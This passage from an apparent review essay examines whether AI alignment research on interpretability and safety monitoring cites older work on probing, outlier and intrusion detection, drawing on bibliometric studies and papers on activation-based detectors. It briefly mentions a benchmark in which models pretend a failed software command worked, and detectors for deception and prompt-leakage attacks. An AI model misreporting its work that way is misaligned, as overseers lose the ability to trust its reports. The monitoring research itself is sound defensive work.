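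When mechanistic interpretability researchers began submitting to academic conferences, natural language processing researchers complained on social media. Jacob Andreas joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Belinkov, who had reviewed the known problems with probes, wrote that one new paper ignored a large body of work from the previous five years. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, that work included direct precedents and better baselines.

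Saphra and Wiegreffe also give activation patching as an example of misplaced credit. Researchers use this technique to find which parts of a model matter, by copying activations from one run of the model into another and seeing how the output changes. In a popular guide, Neel Nanda credited it to a 2022 paper, but Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its use on neural networks to two 2020 papers, one by Jesse Vig and colleagues and one by Atticus Geiger and colleagues. Someone who learned the technique from the guide would have cited the wrong people in good faith. Many guides and tutorials for newcomers also began their account of language-model research in 2021 or 2022, after most of the work on probes and their weaknesses had been done.

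Saphra and Wiegreffe had both published in the older community, the side that felt slighted in the dispute they describe, and much of their evidence for the dispute comes from social media. But they credit the newer group with the field's sudden popularity, and say that its discovery of how pairs of components in a model work together to continue a repeated pattern excited language researchers.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, give the same account, but they take much of it from Saphra and Wiegreffe, so it adds little independent support. Their own literature search is more informative. They searched Web of Science for publications from 2024 and found 23 for "mechanistic interpretability" combined with "machine learning", and 960 for "interpretable machine learning". Research databases don't list work that appears only on blogs and forums, and many people who do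 similar research never use the word "mechanistic". A statistician looking for alignment research on outlier detection would have trouble finding it for the same reasons.

The two communities have since moved closer together. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026) reviews six years of TrustNLP, a workshop on trustworthy language processing. Papers there on explaining models rose from 2 in 2025 to 11 in 2026, and the review links the increase to mechanistic methods, including probes that track concepts while a model runs. These are small numbers from one workshop, but they show mechanistic work reaching a venue where language researchers will read it.

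### How old the references are

If researchers are forgetting older work, it should make up a shrinking share of their citations. *Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh, Rungta and colleagues, 2023) measured this for about 71,500 papers on language processing. About 62% of the cited papers came from the five years before the citing paper. The share that was at least ten years older than the citing paper rose to about 30% in 2014, then fell to about 17.5% in 2021, the lowest in the data.

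That fall looks worse than it is, because reference lists grew by about 42% between 2014 and 2021. Suppose a typical paper had 20 references in 2014, of which 30%, or six, were old. By 2021 the list would have grown to about 28, of which 17.5%, or about five, would be old. It would have lost only one old reference and gained about nine recent ones.

Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, compared language processing with 14 other fields, using about 300,000 preprints. These are the average ages of the references, in years, for some of the fields:

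| Field | 2013 | 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial intelligence | 17.6 | 7.2 |
| Machine learning | 10.9 | 7.6 |
| Language processing | 10.9 | 6.2 |
| Computer vision | 9.5 | 5.9 |
| Cryptography and security | 9.7 | 7.6 |
| Data structures and algorithms | 13.0 | 14.2 |
| Statistical methodology | 13.3 | 14.7 |

All four AI fields changed in the same way, so Nguyen and Eger doubt that language researchers have a bias of their own. They think researchers cite older work less because their fields produce new knowledge faster and faster, which makes older knowledge go out of date sooner.

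Growth alone could produce much of this effect, even if nothing went out of date. In Nguyen and Eger's data, the yearly number of preprints on language processing grew about 32-fold between 2013 and 2022. If a literature grew steadily at that rate, work more than nine years old would make up only about 3% of it. A researcher who picked references from it at random would then cite very little old work. The preprint server's figures make the real literature look younger than it is, since part of the growth came from researchers who had previously published elsewhere.

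Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Citation Amnesia*, disagree that growth is the explanation. They sampled papers from 20 fields in a database of about 240 million and found that many fields had begun to cite less old work. The decline was largest in language processing, at 12.8% from its peak, with machine learning at 5.5%. To allow for growth, they divided the average age of a field's citations by a measure of V, the number of papers it published that year:

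adjusted age = average age / log(V + 1)

The adjusted figure for language processing still fell, by 10.4%, and they concluded that growth did not directly drive the trend.

This adjustment can't settle the matter because it works in the wrong direction. Suppose a field grows from 1,000 to 10,000 papers a year while the average age of its citations stays at eight years. The logarithm rises by a third, so the adjusted age falls by 25% even though citing habits haven't changed. A proper correction would raise the figure for a growing field, since growth makes references younger. Wahle and colleagues' other test is more useful. They found that, for computer science as a whole, the number of papers and the age of citations rose together from 2000 to 2010 (a correlation of 0.62) but moved in opposite directions from 2010 to 2020 (−0.54). The later correlation fits Nguyen and Eger's explanation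 and the earlier one doesn't, though two quantities that both have a trend can easily correlate without one causing the other.

The studies also disagree about what share of references are old. In language processing, Singh and colleagues put the share at 17.5% for 2021, and Nguyen and Eger put it below 4% for 2022. They used different collections of papers, but a gap this large suggests that the details of data collection matter a great deal. All the studies agree that references in language processing have become younger since about 2014.

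Even a perfect measurement of the average age of a paper's references wouldn't show whether it cites the older work that matters. A reference list with an average age of six years may include the one important paper from 1999 when a list with an average age of twelve years doesn't. Singh and colleagues point out that nobody can measure forgetting directly, because experts would have to judge which old papers were relevant and good enough to deserve a citation.

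### Who works with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied co-authorship rather than references. They took 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, classified them by keywords, and mapped the co-authors. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. A few people and papers accounted for most of the links between the fields, with 5% of the papers accounting for more than 85% of them.

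Roytburg and Miller's study is good evidence that AI safety researchers seldom write papers with ethics researchers, but it doesn't cover their contact with statistics or security. Roytburg and Miller measured co-authorship because they consider citation a noisier sign of intellectual contact. That makes the study less useful for judging whether older work has been forgotten, since researchers can cite people they have never written with, as Bai and colleagues cited Bishop. The study also leaves out preprints and forum posts, where much of the work on alignment first appears.

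*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) looked at what alignment papers cite, though for another purpose. In a pilot with ten papers, none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%, and Navaie was the only coder. Also, a paper that announces a new result can hardly cite a replication of it. The pilot is better evidence about how often alignment researchers check each other's claims than about whether they read older work.

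None of these studies measured citations from alignment research to anomaly detection, early studies of probes, or intrusion detection. A proper study would randomly sample papers on monitoring and have experts in each older field list what the authors should have known.

### What some reference lists contain

For example, Johnston and colleagues, who tested detectors on models with Alice and Bob quirks, list 26 references. These include the 2000 paper that introduced the local outlier factor, an outlier detection method, and several papers on detecting backdoors. They include none of the critiques of probing and nothing on intrusion detection.

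Johnston and colleagues acknowledge older work better than the ages of their references suggest. Their 26 references are 3.5 years old on average, and only one is at least ten years old. But one of the others is a 2019 survey of outlier detection, which they cite when they say that many of their methods come from that field. A single recent survey can represent decades of research, but studies of citation age count it as a recent reference.

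Some of the missing references matter more than others. The critiques of probing apply to only a few of the paper's detectors, because most of them learn only from trusted data. The intrusion-detection literature applies to all of them, because its main lesson is that a detector's usefulness depends on its false positive rate and on how rare the target is. Johnston and colleagues report their results as AUROCs, which give neither figure. Omitting this literature does little harm here, since they call the experiments exploratory and warn that the detectors aren't ready for high-stakes use, but it would be more serious in a paper that recommended an alarm for a live service.

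Other recent papers also cite older work. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, try to flag unsafe prompts after learning only from safe ones. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) is about attempts to extract the hidden instructions that a company gives its chatbot. The table lists some of the older work that these and other papers cite. It records only citations, so a paper may still discuss a subject that is missing from its row.

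| Newer work | Some of the older work it cites |
| --- | --- |
| Chen and colleagues | One-class classification (1999), and warnings about outlier detection in many dimensions (2001 and 2012) |
| *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* | A general survey of anomaly detection, and a handbook of statistical methods |
| Keenan and colleagues | A paper on detecting influential observations in linear regression |
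| *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* | Linear probes (2016) and control tasks (2019) |
| Gao | General work on controls for probing |

These examples are hand-picked, so they can't show how common such citations are, but they do show that at least some alignment researchers read the older literature. One of them, the paper on deception probes, came out of AI Safety Camp, a programme within the safety community.

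The older literature also helped Chen and colleagues define their problem. Statisticians had long warned that outliers are hard to find in data with many dimensions, because the distances between points become nearly equal. A language model's activations have thousands of dimensions, so Chen and colleagues asked why outlier detection should work on them. They answer that similar prompts activate mostly the same few features. They convert activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, group the safe prompts into clusters, and compare a new prompt with the nearest cluster on a small set of those features.

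On Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, this method had an AUROC of 0.937, compared with 0.913 for the Mahalanobis distance. On the larger Gemma 4, it scored 0.856, compared with 0.901 for the Mahalanobis distance, while a second version that learned its features scored 0.904. The old warning therefore led to a new idea, but the Mahalanobis distance, which does not account for the warning, did nearly as well. A linear probe trained on labelled examples scored highest on both models, with 0.972 on Llama and 0.983 on Gemma.

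Two other papers from 2026 use the same basic idea but present it differently. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) call for "a fresh approach" in which a system learns what acceptable prompts look like and flags whatever departs from them. It is fair to call this fresh compared with most chatbot guardrails, which learn from harmful examples, but the method is the novelty detection that Bishop described in 1994. Ganguly and colleagues present their system as out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, so readers can find the connection to Bishop's work through that field.

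Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) also borrow from OOD detection in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained classifiers to recognise unsafe conversations, then tested them on seven kinds of misbehaviour missing from the training data, such as pretending that a failed software command had worked. At a low false positive rate, the classifiers caught 39% of these cases on average. Adding the Mahalanobis distance and perplexity raised this to 45%, a larger gain than they got from a classifier with 20 times as many parameters.

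In their paragraph on earlier OOD detection, they cite nothing dated before 2018, although they credit Mahalanobis's 1936 paper where they describe their method. Like Bai and colleagues before them, they cite Lee and colleagues and later papers for applying his distance to activations. They write that high perplexity often indicates a foreign input, but in that paragraph they don't mention the earlier cases in which foreign data had scored as more normal than familiar data on likelihood and perplexity.

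Alignment researchers often learned these methods from OOD research in deep learning, so they could fail to credit older work and also miss its warnings if OOD researchers had already lost touch with part of the older field. Diers and Pigorsch's complaint about neglected outlier research suggests that this happened, but the loss was only partial, since Nalisnick and colleagues and Ren and colleagues both cited Bishop.

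### Why the connections fail

Nguyen and Eger's explanation, that the field moves quickly, fits the oldest work best. Bishop's paper was 28 years old when Bai and colleagues credited Lee and colleagues with being the first to fit a simple model to training examples. In a literature that doubles every few years, papers that old are a tiny part of what there is to read.

Saphra and Wiegreffe's account of two communities explains the gap in Burns and colleagues' references more plausibly than speed or vocabulary does. People tend to cite what their colleagues discuss, and in 2022 the people discussing truth and deception in language models were mostly not those who had spent years debating parts of speech. Speed can't explain the gap because the missing probing studies were one to seven years old, and language researchers often cite papers of that age. Vocabulary can't explain it because both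 groups used the word "probe", so a search for it would have found the older studies.

Vocabulary probably matters more for anomaly detection, which has had many names. Someone who searches for "jailbreak detection" or "activation monitoring" won't find a 1994 paper on novelty detection in oil pipelines. As a rough comparison, mechanistic anomaly detection took its name from the older field, and both Johnston and colleagues and Keenan and colleagues cite statistical work from before 2015. Two papers are weak evidence, but they fit the idea that a shared name helps researchers find older work.

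A new name can also attract people, which gives researchers a reason to keep it. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that students and funders wanted mechanistic interpretability, and that language researchers began to use the label for work they had been doing for years. This brought them together with the researchers already using the label, but made it harder to tell from the label alone which ideas were old.

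A forum post doesn't go to expert reviewers, who are among the people most likely to notice a missing reference, but readers can point one out within hours. In the 2023 argument, one commenter added another example of parallel work, on testing explanations of a network by intervening on it. Christiano credited earlier work even in the forum post where he introduced mechanistic anomaly detection. Publishing on forums seems to have done more to make the newer work hard for researchers in older fields to find than to discourage alignment researchers from citing others.

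Some missing references need no explanation. TrajGuard (Liu et al.) describes in an appendix how it computes the Mahalanobis distance and cites no source for it there. The distance is named after its inventor, so nobody would take the omission for a claim to have invented it.

A paper can cite older work and still miss its lesson. *Understanding AI from the Inside* credits Hewitt and Liang with control tasks but leaves out the fixed labels that make them work. Researchers also sometimes arrive at a safeguard without citing the literature that called for it. Feng and colleagues included 500 harmless conversations translated into Swahili in their benchmark, to measure how often a detector mistakes unfamiliar conversations for unsafe ones. They suggest that developers add harmless but unfamiliar examples like these to the training data, so that the detector stops treating them as foreign. Ruff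 and colleagues had already given the same advice, using a cat of a newly created breed as their example.
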